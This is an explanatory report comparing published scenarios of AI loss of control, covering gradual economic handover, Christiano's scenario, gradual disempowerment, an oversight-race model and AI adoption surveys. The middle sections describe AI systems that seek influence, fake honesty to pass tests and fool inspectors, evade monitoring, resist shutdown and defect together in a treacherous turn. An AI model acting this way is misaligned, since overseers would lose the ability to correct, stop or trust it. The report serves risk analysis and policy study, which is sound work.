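# Civilian and military pathways in published scenarios of AI loss of control

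## What is a loss-of-control scenario, and how can scenarios be sorted by where control slips?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a state in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop important AI systems and have no clear way to regain that ability. The worry is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced it. Detailed scenarios are more recent, and they differ in where the failure starts. Some place it in an economy and a government that gradually hand over their work to AI, some in armed forces and the rivalry of great powers, and some inside the company that builds the AI. A government that expects the failure to start in its own ministries will take different precautions from one that expects it to start in a missile battery or a company's data centre.

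### What counts as losing control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss-of-control scenarios as those in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The previous year's *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) instead required "no clear path to regaining control". If a country could switch off the AI that runs its power grid only by going without electricity for months, it would still have a clear path to regaining control, so the 2025 definition would not apply, but the 2026 definition might.

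Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, reviewed laws, policy plans and papers. They found that definitions also differ on whether the AI has to be more intelligent than humans, whether humans lose control or only oversight, and whether they can regain it. They propose grading loss of control by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviations", the lowest grade, do some harm but stay below the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event. A chatbot that insults a customer is a deviation, and its owner can turn it off. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the example. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) mainly distinguishes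 between extremely costly recovery and impossible recovery, because a response plan helps only where recovery is possible.

### Active and passive loss

In active loss of control, AI systems work against human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. Somebody could cause this deliberately by instructing a capable system to resist interference and ignore later orders. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising control. Bengio gives several possible reasons. The system's decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. A competitor may delegate more to AI, so that everyone else has to follow or fall behind. Or people may trust the system and not be required to check it. Researchers have long documented this kind of trust as "automation bias", the habit of relying complacently on what an automated system recommends.

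Both active and passive loss of control can occur in military and civilian settings. An officer who approves every target on a screen within seconds has stopped exercising control, even though no machine resisted him, so the loss is passive. A civilian example of active loss is a trading program that works against the bank's control by concealing its losses.

Researchers have studied passive loss of control much less than active loss. Bengio noted that passive loss had received particularly little study, and a year later Bengio and colleagues confined their chapter to active loss, leaving passive loss to a footnote and a partial discussion elsewhere. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) also left out passive loss in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which rated 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, such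 as strategic deception and autonomous replication (the ability to copy itself and keep running). They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence leans towards the risk but has serious weaknesses. The main weakness is that no study showed convincingly that its results carry over from the laboratory to real use. The rating does not mean that the risk is small, and it covers only systems from mid-2025 or before.

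Any comparison of pathways therefore starts from uneven evidence. Many of the civilian scenarios depend on passive loss, and few experiments provide evidence for or against it. That lack of evidence is not a sign that passive loss is unlikely.

### Misalignment, delegation, the point of no return and coercive power

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The fault can lie in the goal, as when a video app that maximises viewing time keeps a child awake past midnight, against the parents' wishes. It can also lie in what the system learned from its training. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

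A system can be misaligned without being out of control. Uuk and colleagues point out that a system will stay controllable if it robustly pursues what its developers intend, but that good enough safeguards might also contain a misaligned one. Loss of control can also occur without misalignment, and Stix and colleagues include simple malfunctions as a possible trigger.

Delegation means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person used to carry out or check. For example, a household delegates when it lets an app pay its bills. The household can take the task back later if someone still knows what the bills are.

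The point of no return is the moment after which humans can no longer take back control. In many scenarios, nothing marks this moment, and people notice the problem only after it has passed.

Coercive power is the ability to compel people by physical force, and armies and police hold most of it. A court can order a tenant out of a flat, but if the tenant refuses, officers have to enforce the order. Civilian scenarios most need to explain how an AI would gain this power, because running a bank does not give software command of anyone with a gun.

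### What a scenario is for

A scenario is a concrete story of how events could unfold. It is meant to expose assumptions and is not by itself a forecast. An author who has to name institutions, dates and motives has to decide who hands what to whom, so readers can identify the step that looks wrong. This detail is useful because Bengio and colleagues count the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control.

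But every added detail also makes the story less probable. The probability that A and B both happen equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A, so it can't exceed the probability of A. A story with six steps, each 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, has about a 26 per cent chance of coming true.

People often judge a more detailed scenario to be more probable, and the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 how a plausible cause leads to this error. They told students about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of 115 students, 58 per cent chose the second, which cannot be more probable than the first. The error rate fell to 29 per cent when the age was that of an unrelated Mr G. and so no longer helped to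 explain the heart attack.

Another of their experiments is closer to scenario writing. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked four possible findings by likelihood. One group's list included the finding that he had killed an employee, and the other group's version added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. The version with the motive received the higher average ranking, although he might have killed for revenge, in self-defence, or for many other reasons.

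Loss-of-control scenarios contain many such motives. "An army puts an AI in charge of its drones because its rival has just done so" sounds more plausible than "An army puts an AI in charge of its drones", but it is strictly less likely. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* makes the same criticism of futurists in general.

However, the rule is a reason to doubt only an individual scenario. Many different scenarios can lead to the same outcome, and the chance that at least one of them happens may be considerable even if each is improbable. It is therefore safer to compare pathways by the steps that many scenarios share than by how convincing any single scenario feels.

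### Two existing ways of sorting scenarios

A comparison from 2021 covers seven prominent stories of AI takeover, among them the AI researcher Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like". Takeover there means that AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. Three variables are enough to tell the stories apart:

- Speed: AI capabilities either jump within a very short time or grow step by step.
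- Number: the outcome is either unipolar, with one AI project or system far ahead, or multipolar, with several close together. In a unipolar story the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others.
- Type of alignment failure: in an "outer" failure the training objective itself rewards the wrong thing, while in an "inner" failure the system picks up some different objective during training.

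A system's objective affects how soon a scenario reaches the point of no return. In the slow scenarios, a system that aims to make the world look good to human judges must become very capable before it can take control without the judges noticing. A system that aims only to maximize output has less need to make things look good, so it can reach that point sooner.

However, none of the three variables covers where the systems operate. A fast, unipolar takeover after an inner failure could begin in a company's data centre or in a defence ministry's. All seven stories also involve highly capable AI that makes and carries out its own plans, so they leave out people relying too heavily on mediocre software.

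In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) sorts risks of human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential by how the catastrophe develops. In the "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe. A single superintelligent system reaches into every part of society and becomes harder to stop with each gain in resources. In the "accumulative" hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that spread through particular sectors, interact, and weaken society's ability to recover. Society eventually collapses after a trigger that it would have survived in a healthier state.

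Kasirzadeh's worked example, set in 2040, combines manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and the erosion of rights. A cyberattack on power grids across three continents then causes the weakened system to fail. Markets collapse, unrest spreads, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The example starts in civilian life and ends in fighting, which fits her view that the economic, political and military parts of the global system are closely linked.

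She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before, yet humanity survived and recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can spread, but is much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent.

A society can break down in the accumulative way she describes while every AI system in it still obeys someone, such as a criminal gang or a security service. A scenario can therefore be "accumulative" without being a "passive loss" of control, or the reverse.

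### Three questions to ask of any scenario

Neither sorting separates the place where a failure starts from the reasons it continues, or from the way machines come to hold force. Three questions do:

- Where does control first slip?
- What keeps people from correcting it?
- How does coercive power pass to AI?

In a hypothetical case, a port company hands the scheduling of its ships and trains to an AI system. Ports that do this take business from ports that do not, so the practice spreads, a process called competitive selection. After five years, the human planners have retired and nobody can draw up a timetable by hand. Auditors then discover that the system has been holding back certain cargoes for reasons no one can explain, and the transport ministry wants to switch it off.

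The army objects to the shutdown because a neighbouring country is massing troops and the army's supplies move on the same timetable. Parliament comes to treat the port as a matter of national survival and forbids the shutdown. Political scientists call this securitization, which means coming to treat an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. When protesters block the gates, the police let the system direct their armed patrol drones to keep the port open.

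This scenario can be called civilian because of where it began, or military because of why nobody stopped it. Control first slipped in a private company, around the time the last planner left. The army kept people from correcting it, and AI gained coercive power through the police. People who label the scenario differently may agree on all of these events but would still propose different remedies. Those who call it civilian would keep a few planners on the payroll, while those who call it military would give the army a supply line that does not depend on the port's software.

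A scenario's locus is the setting in which control first slips. The three main loci in published scenarios are the civilian economy and government, the armed forces, and the AI company. Stix and colleagues give a similar list as examples of high-stakes places to use AI: critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development.

In "What failure looks like", control slips largely in civilian settings. The same is true of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because institutions stop needing them, without any AI plotting to seize power. In a treacherous turn, a misaligned AI behaves well while it is weak and acts against humans once it can win. This can begin inside an AI company before any customer has used the system. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, mixes company, government and military so thoroughly that readers could disagree about where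 control slips.

Scenarios in which control slips at an AI company have their own category because a fault that enters a model during training goes wherever the model is used, including ministries, armed forces, shops and banks. Most AI companies are private businesses, so these scenarios could otherwise be filed under the civilian economy.

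## How does control slip when an economy is handed over gradually?

Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019) and the later idea of gradual disempowerment are two leading accounts of how control could slip in civilian life. In both, people hand over work to AI a little at a time and like the results, so the two are easy to confuse. They differ on whether anything has to be wrong with the AI for people to lose control.

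Christiano's scenario has two parts, and the second can grow out of the first. He offered it as an alternative to the stock image of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. He meant to describe what would happen if things went wrong, and wrote in the comments under the post that, in his median expectation, people align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Part I: systems that pursue what people can measure

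Suppose Alice's campaign wants Bob's vote. It can try a hundred messages and keep the ones that work, because the results arrive quickly and are easy to count. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants, because the campaign has nothing to count and the answer becomes clear only long after the election. Christiano argues that machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, which gives goals that people can measure a growing advantage over goals that they can't.

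Institutions already use measurable proxies for what they want, such as reported crime for safety or profit for value to customers. At first the proxy and the real goal improve together. But a police force can cut reported crime by preventing crime or by making it tedious to report, and a powerful enough AI system will find both methods. People notice, correct the measure and forbid the trick, which is enough for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complex for people to work out how to repair it, so they hand the repairs to AI too, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Large reforms then meet resistance from millions of AI systems, each still pursuing its own simple target.

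There may be no date on which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a while, and serious thinkers can disagree over whether the AI systems' purposes are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Many voters sense that something is wrong, but most of the reforms they demand don't address the cause. A country that slows the handover falls behind economically and militarily, so fear of military weakness is one reason no country reverses course, even in this civilian scenario.

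### Part II: systems that seek influence

Training an AI system means searching through a huge number of possible behaviors and keeping those that score well. Suppose the search finds a system that seeks influence and understands its situation well enough to predict that a high score will bring it more influence. It will score as well as a system that simply aims to do the job, so no one can distinguish the two by their scores.

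Christiano was unsure how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. It could happen often because influence is useful for many goals, whereas the goal developers intend is a narrow target. But training changes a system in small steps, so the system may settle on roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to fake it. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to avoid it.

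Testing AI systems for honesty may not help much. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, then seeming honest becomes the best way to gain responsibility. To catch systems that are pretending, inspectors need to understand more than those systems do. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the inspectors must also be AI, and they may be pretending too because they were trained in the same kind of way.

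For a long time the influence-seeking systems are useful, running profitable services and giving sensible policy advice. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with the money or a law enforcement system seizes resources to avoid being shut down. People deal with these cases one by one. A society that is good at stopping small failures may therefore never see a medium-sized one that would frighten it into doing more.

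The point of no return comes when society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Until then, an influence-seeking system does best by behaving well. Afterwards, it may gain more from the chaos such a failure would cause. Christiano expected the failure to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail under the shock and make it worse, pushing others further from their training conditions until they failed too. This would be a treacherous turn by many systems instead of one. He also described a quiet version, in which leaders find that they still hold office but their institutions no longer follow their orders.

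One commenter on the post doubted that the most influential systems would risk a catastrophe, since they have the most to lose and could police each other instead. The world's leaders could likewise all launch coups on the same day, but nobody expects them to. Another commenter replied that something similar happened in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power without a strong agreement among them. Many defections can therefore come close together without a central plot. But those commanders were exploiting a central government that was already falling apart, so the example is weaker evidence about whether AI systems would bring down a government that still worked. A later reader found the scenario less credible on rereading, because Christiano never specifies which shocks would be unrecoverable, or whether the AI systems would need to control armies or only basic infrastructure.

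### Gradual disempowerment: institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that humanity could permanently lose its influence through small improvements in AI, without the abrupt takeover described in most other scenarios. They start from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well. As evidence for this, *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that humanity has become more numerous, richer and longer-lived despite wars and pollution.

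People have kept control of economies and governments partly through formal means, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have never been able to run without them.

- **Economy.** A company needs workers and has to pay them, and their pay lets them demand things from other companies. If AI does the work better and for less, most people lose their wages and, with them, most of their say over what the economy produces. Companies can carry on trading with each other. People lose further influence when managers leave the decisions to AI too.
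- **State.** A government needs citizens to pay taxes and staff its offices, and to serve as soldiers and police. Rentier states, which live mainly on oil or similar income, depend much less on their taxpayers and often give them little say. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position. It could issue every permit on time and still offer citizens no way to change its course.
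- **Culture.** A song, a rumour or a political creed used to spread only if people made it and passed it on, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can write, recommend and reply to one another without a person in between, and media companies can tune the result to whatever holds attention.

Each loss makes the others harder to prevent. When companies replace workers with AI, the workers have less money to support a party or a newspaper, and the companies have more to spend on lobbying. Voters who get their politics from AI-written material may not vote for rules that would protect their influence, and without those rules companies replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

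People can lose control this way even if every AI system does what its operator wants. Guaranteeing such obedience would prevent the disaster in Christiano's Part II, but it might speed up gradual disempowerment, because people could rely on AI sooner and for more tasks. Part I falls between these cases. Its systems pursue the targets people set, but those targets are poor proxies for what people want, which Christiano also counted as an alignment failure.

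### A worked example: the insurer, its regulator and the voters

A hypothetical home insurer lets an AI system settle claims. The system pays claims within an hour and costs a fifth as much as the claims department, and within two years every rival uses one. Customers are pleased, and most claims handlers leave the profession.

The insurer then lets AI set its prices as well, and each household's premium changes daily. The regulator's forty inspectors used to read claims files, but they can't check ten million prices a day. So the regulator buys an AI auditor and instructs it to raise an alarm if complaints or refusals exceed a limit.

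In the third round, the claims system finds that people often give up if it asks for one more photograph at the right moment. An abandoned claim does not count as a refusal, and tired people rarely complain, so costs fall while the regulator's figures for refusals and complaints both improve. When the board finds out, it orders a simpler process. The company's AI forecasts a loss, the investors' AI systems agree, and the share price drops by a quarter in an afternoon. The forecast is correct because no rival has simplified its own process, and the board backs down.

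Voters then elect a party that campaigned for the right to have a person review any claim. But the finance ministry now collects much less tax from wages and much more from companies like the insurer, and its AI advisers calculate, again correctly, that the reform would raise premiums and reduce revenue. News feeds promote the story about higher premiums because it holds attention. Parliament passes a weaker law under which the regulator must define an adequate review, although nobody left on the regulator's staff has ever settled a claim.

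Every system in this story followed its operator's instructions. People first began to lose control when the inspectors stopped reading files, which seemed a sensible saving at the time. 80,000 Hours describes a similar sequence, in which the first companies and politicians to use AI experience only success, and boards later learn that their share price collapses if they overrule the AI.

This would become Christiano's Part II if the claims system also aimed to keep its own position. It would behave perfectly until, say, a winter storm left a million households dependent on it, and then stop following instructions.

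### What each account assumes

| Assumption about | Part I | Part II | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's goals | Systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want | Some systems seek influence and hide it | Systems follow their operators' directions |
| The AI's abilities | Systems hit measurable targets better than human reasoning can, and people can't repair them unaided | Systems can pass tests and outwit inspectors | Systems do most work, including decisions, better or more cheaply than people |
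| Why people keep delegating | The figures look good, and a country that brakes falls behind | The systems are useful, and people deal with the small failures | Those who hold back lose to those who don't |
| Why people can't turn back | Repairs depend on more AI of the same kind | Society could not recover if many systems failed together | Institutions no longer need people's work or taxes |

All three accounts also depend on AI spreading widely before anything irreversible happens. Christiano thought that if capabilities rose fast enough, much the same problems would occur inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. Control would then be lost within an AI company rather than in the wider civilian economy. A gradual handover could also take little calendar time, and Christiano conceded in the comments that the period in Part I might look brief to an onlooker.

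### Would obedient AI leave somebody in charge?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 critique, accepts that states will have less reason to look after citizens whose labour has no economic value. But it doubts that heads of government and the leaders of the top AI companies would lose power if AI does what they tell it. On this view, the gradual disempowerment argument gives good reason to fear that a small number of owners, executives and officials will gain too much power, but little reason to think that all humans will lose it.

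If a small group ruled through obedient AI, everyone else might suffer terribly, but this would not count as loss of control because humans could still direct and stop the systems.

The paper's reply is that nearly all AI is developed and run by companies, ministries and other organisations, which tend to preserve themselves. AI that is faithful to a company serves the company's survival and growth, which may differ from what anyone in it wants, including the chief executive.

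The strength of this reply depends on competition. The insurer's board gave in because its rivals would have taken its customers. A company without close rivals could change course, and so could a government whose AI industry was far ahead of every other country's. Even the insurer's board could have given the order, and only the expense deterred it. An economy of companies in that position would have a clear but very expensive way to regain control, so it might count as out of control under the 2026 definition from Bengio and colleagues but not under the 2025 one.

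Ordinary people might also keep some influence if they owned shares in the AI companies, or if governments taxed the companies and paid everyone an income. 80,000 Hours lists progressive taxes on AI revenue among the remedies the paper suggests, along with AI delegates that would represent people's interests. Shares or a state income could replace lost wages, but people would keep that money only as long as courts and parliaments upheld their claims to it. If that changed, people whose work nobody needs couldn't threaten to strike.

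Writers also disagree about whether handing decisions to AI is bad. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, humans are selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI could handle many problems better and even increase people's effective control. The paper's guess is that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. 80,000 Hours agrees that some versions could look like utopia, and sees the danger in an unintentional handover that few people would endorse. Even if AI governed well, people would still have lost control if they could not remove it from power.

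### Would people notice and turn back?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that society could respond to the problems as they emerge. Obedient AI might even help, since a wise adviser would presumably warn its user. One of the paper's authors answered such a suggestion online by asking who would act on the warning. If the adviser told its user that the country was drifting towards disempowerment and needed massive government reform, the user would know about the problem but still have only one vote.

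Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues at greater length that the gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis for including only feedback loops that make the danger worse. He also expects loops that slow it down. For instance, job losses could lead to strikes, and strikes to laws that delay the next round of automation.

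He adds that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. He argues that the expectation of transformative AI could likewise cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. He also borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

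This is a good reason to doubt that events would unfold as smoothly as the gradual stories describe, but a weaker reason to expect a good ending. Jedlička says only that the path may branch, reverse or jump. People's reactions can also do harm, as when the bank's customers ruined a sound bank. A frightened public might force governments to slow AI down, or it might set off the kind of conflict that Christiano expected to trigger the collapse in Part II.

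The insurer's customers and board noticed the problem in the third round, but the board had no remedy that its rivals could not undercut. A law binding every insurer would have provided one. The objection is therefore strongest early on, while the regulator still employs people who understand claims and the government still depends on taxes from wages. It is weaker where the rivals are in different countries, since no parliament can bind them all.

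Evidence could settle some of this, but the theory makes few testable predictions. A commenter on the online version of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for more concrete scenarios and more of the empirical claims the argument relies on, and gave the passage on rentier states as an example of what they wanted.

### A model of the race between AI and its overseers

Catching problems in time depends partly on whether oversight improves as fast as AI does. EleutherAI, an AI research group, built a mathematical model of this race in 2026. The model covers only the labour that goes into building new AI and excludes gradual disempowerment, so it is mainly relevant to Christiano's account.

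EleutherAI divides AI labour into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work is misbehaviour that a sufficiently good later audit would flag, and that tends to produce more of the same in future systems. The main variables are:

- *q*, the uncooperative share of AI labour, which starts at 5 per cent
- *k*, or "leakage", the rate at which cooperative AI produces uncooperative work by accident
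- *r*, how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work, with 1 meaning equally well
- *f*, the share of misbehaviour that developers have both found and fixed.

In a simplified version, with *r* equal to 1, no human labour and no work thrown away by safety filters, the uncooperative share of newly produced AI labour is:

(1 − *f*) × [*k*(1 − *q*) + *q*]

If this is larger than *q*, the uncooperative share rises. Suppose 5 of 100 units of AI labour are uncooperative, leakage is 6 per cent, and fixes catch 30 per cent of the problem. The 5 uncooperative units reproduce themselves, and the other 95 leak another 5.7. Fixes reduce this total of 10.7 to about 7.5, so the uncooperative share grows from 5 towards 7.5 per cent. With these illustrative numbers, the share levels off at about 12 per cent, or between 6 and 7 per cent if leakage is halved.

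In the full model, *f* changes over time. Cooperative AI and human developers build better monitoring, while uncooperative AI develops ways to evade it. Growing complexity makes misbehaviour harder to find even if no system is hiding anything. Under EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share levels off at about 25 per cent, well above the 10 per cent threshold that the group somewhat arbitrarily sets for high risk.

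AI labour overtakes human labour after about a year on this path, and the uncooperative share passes 10 per cent roughly 1.4 years after that. Nothing special happens at either moment, which fits Christiano's expectation that there may be no recognisable date of failure. This is weak support, because the equations are smooth by design and hold most of the important rates constant. EleutherAI notes that a sudden jump in leakage would produce an abrupt failure.

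The share would stay below 10 per cent if leakage were halved, if uncooperative AI reproduced about 30 per cent less effectively, if monitoring roughly tripled, or if fixes came about six times as fast. Faster fixes alone can't push it below about 8 per cent, because developers can fix only what they have found. Better human work at the outset does not help in the long run, because AI soon does far more of the work than humans do.

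These results depend heavily on the crude assumption that all AI misbehaviour reproduces itself. EleutherAI says this is not true today but expects it to become more true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5 per cent. The model also keeps policy fixed, so nobody in it responds to bad news by moving money from building AI to making it safe. Jedlička finds this kind of corrective feedback missing from the gradual scenarios.

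The model's results partly show whether people would notice. When EleutherAI ran it many times with different plausible values, 35 per cent of the runs ended well. Among runs where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's level when AI labour equalled human labour, 60 per cent ended well, compared with 29 per cent of those where it was higher. A rise in observed misbehaviour is therefore a useful warning, but the absence of a rise proves little, because every good run had a bad counterpart whose rate of observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely. EleutherAI therefore recommends preserving old AI models and the conditions in which developers used them, so that later audits can show how much misbehaviour the original audits missed. It has already found signs of such a gap in the reports that the AI company Anthropic publishes on its models,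 where newer tests find more misbehaviour in the same model.

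## Which civilian work is handed over first, in the scenarios and in fact?

The insurer in the worked example handed its claims to AI first and its pricing second, and the regulator's inspections followed. The argument for gradual disempowerment does not depend on that order, and the gradual scenarios include little about which work is handed over first. The order still matters because it determines who is left to notice a mistake. Surveys and company records from 2025 and 2026 show part of the actual order. More firms use AI for marketing than for any other work, while software is where AI has taken over most of the work itself.

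### The order the scenarios give

Christiano's argument about measurable goals in *What failure looks like* implies that sales and routine office work should be handed over early, since a company can count replies or processed forms the same day. The argument is less helpful for whole institutions, and Christiano lists corporations, investors, law enforcement and legislation without ordering them. Legislation seems likely to be handed over late, because a law may take years to succeed or fail, but it could come sooner if people design laws to look helpful, as Christiano says they may, because voters react to appearances quickly.

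In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues discuss the economy, culture and the state side by side, and don't say which is handed over first. Within business and law, though, they describe AI taking on minor or preparatory work before large decisions. Companies have already delegated some small choices in product recommendation, trading and logistics, and may later delegate hiring and investment. Lawyers already use AI to draft contracts and analyse documents, and they can imagine AI later drafting and interpreting legislation, and even deciding cases.

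Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes a full sequence of automation and then deliberately varies it. In his first story, software that studies a company's cash flow and communications replaces managers, sometimes including the chief executive. Highly automated companies in construction, utilities and similar industries begin to trade mostly with one another. One of them then builds an AI engineer, and within a few years machines replace nearly all the remaining staff. In his second story, engineers automate their own jobs first, and their software later produces the AI manager. In a third, managers are again replaced first, but banks automate themselves to keep up, whereas in the first story companies abandon them as too slow.

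All these stories end in human extinction. Critch argues that competition to produce more will remove slow ways of working, whoever uses them, so the order in which work is handed over does not affect the outcome.

That may be right if nothing interrupts the process, but the order of handover could affect the chance of an interruption. In Critch's first story, companies abandon banks, and auditors can learn little without the paper trail. In the third, the banks stay, regulators can still demand reports on spending, and some people ask governments for a shutdown. The request fails because governments can't carry out a shutdown without a civil war. The third story ends no better than the first, but people in it have more warning and more chances to act.

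### What should decide the order

Four features should make a job go early:

- **Digital inputs.** AI can read an invoice far more easily than it can find a leak under a floor.
- **Cheap checking.** A programmer can test a new function in seconds, while a bad court judgment may take years of appeals to correct.
- **Low liability.** A poor advertisement wastes a little money, but a wrong dose can kill a patient.
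- **Strong competition.** A shop that keeps its prices high loses customers to its rivals, and a land registry has no rivals.

Software and most marketing score well on all four. Finance has digital inputs and fierce competition, but one error can ruin a firm. Legal drafting should be handed over long before judging, since a lawyer can read a draft contract in an afternoon and a court has no competitors. Public administration also lacks competitors, so it should be handed over late, although Kulveit and colleagues describe other pressures on governments to adopt AI. AI could make administration cheaper, other states may adopt it, and an AI system that rulers control does not take bribes or build its own power base as an official might.

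They also name two pressures that could speed up the process. First, employers have to pay people a minimum wage and make social security contributions for them, but face few comparable costs for AI. Second, people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take over. A profession could then run short of recruits before AI can do its work, which would push employers to use AI sooner and leave fewer people able to take the work back.

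### Drafting, supervised action and dependence

A firm "uses AI" if its owner asks a chatbot to polish a letter, and also if software runs its warehouse. To compare adoption figures with the scenarios, it helps to separate three levels of delegation:

- **Drafting:** AI produces text, code or advice, and nothing happens until a person uses it.
- **Supervised action:** AI takes the step itself, and a person reviews it and could do the work instead.
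- **Dependence:** AI acts, and nobody could take over.

An AI that suggests which medicines a pharmacist should reorder is drafting. If it places the order itself and the pharmacist checks it that evening, that is supervised action. The pharmacy becomes dependent on AI once no one there knows how to order and the suppliers accept orders only from machines.

People can stop reviewing an AI system's work long before they depend on it. A pharmacist who no longer checks the orders has given up supervision but can resume it tomorrow. This stage is easy to miss because the work continues as before and the change still takes little effort to reverse.

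In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described two ways dependence might arise. People may have no other way of getting the work done, or the automated system may be powerful enough to stop them from taking the work back. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he pictured a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains. A lack of understanding is enough to leave people with no other way of getting the work done, but the system can stop them from taking it back only if it has some economic or physical power over them.

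### What American firms use AI for

The US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of American businesses every two weeks. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the Bureau changed its main question on AI in November 2025. The Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and now asks about use in any business function, so the old and new figures do not form a continuous series.

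On the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to the consultancy Kent Applied's chart of the survey, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Most of the rise came after early May, since the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17 to 20 per cent for the months up to then. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the latest six surveys and found that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8 per cent of those with 20 to 49.

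Estimates of AI use also depend on whether firms or individuals are surveyed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) notes that at the end of 2025 about 18 per cent of firms reported using AI, while about 41 per cent of individuals said they used generative AI for work. The gap arises partly because large firms employ many people, and partly because some workers use AI when their firm has not formally adopted it.

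*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a longer set of questions that the Bureau asked between November 2025 and early 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10 per cent. Among firms that used AI, 52 per cent used it for sales and marketing, 45 per cent for strategy and business development, and 41 per cent for information technology. The fewest used it for distribution, production and sourcing.

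Much of this fits the four features. Marketing is digital and its results can be counted quickly, while production and distribution involve physical goods. Strategy is harder to explain, because a bad strategy can take years to show and might ruin a firm. The likely reason is that most of this use is drafting. If a manager asks AI for a business plan and then decides what to do with it, the plan doesn't need to be easy to check, and the manager remains responsible. The four features should matter much more once AI acts on its own.

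Writing or editing was the most common use of generative AI among workers, at 85 per cent, followed by searching for information and analysing documents. Two thirds of the firms using AI said that it helped with tasks but did not replace any. Among firms that had replaced tasks, 71 per cent had replaced only a few. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, only 2 per cent of firms reported that AI had led them to cut jobs, although cuts were more common where AI had spread to more business functions. The gradual disempowerment argument depends on workers losing wages, which had barely begun at the start of 2026.

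Small businesses may be shifting their use of AI from marketing towards financial decisions. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its training programme for small businesses, a group that does not represent small firms in general. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that the share of AI users who applied it to financial analysis and planning rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 42 per cent, while the share using it to write marketing material fell from 74 to 65 per cent. But these owners still mostly use AI for drafting. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of AI users in the same survey relied on chatbots and only 18 per cent used agents, which can carry out a series of steps on their own.

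Agents are more common in big companies. The consultancy McKinsey found in August 2026 that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling them up. Of the survey figures, this one comes closest to measuring supervised action, but it does not show how much the agents may do without approval. Only 37 per cent of McKinsey's respondents reported any effect of AI on earnings. If most firms see no effect, those that hold back are not yet losing much, so the competitive pressure described in the scenarios may still be weak. But Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more broadly also performed better commercially. This could be because AI improves performance or because successful firms have more money to spend on it.

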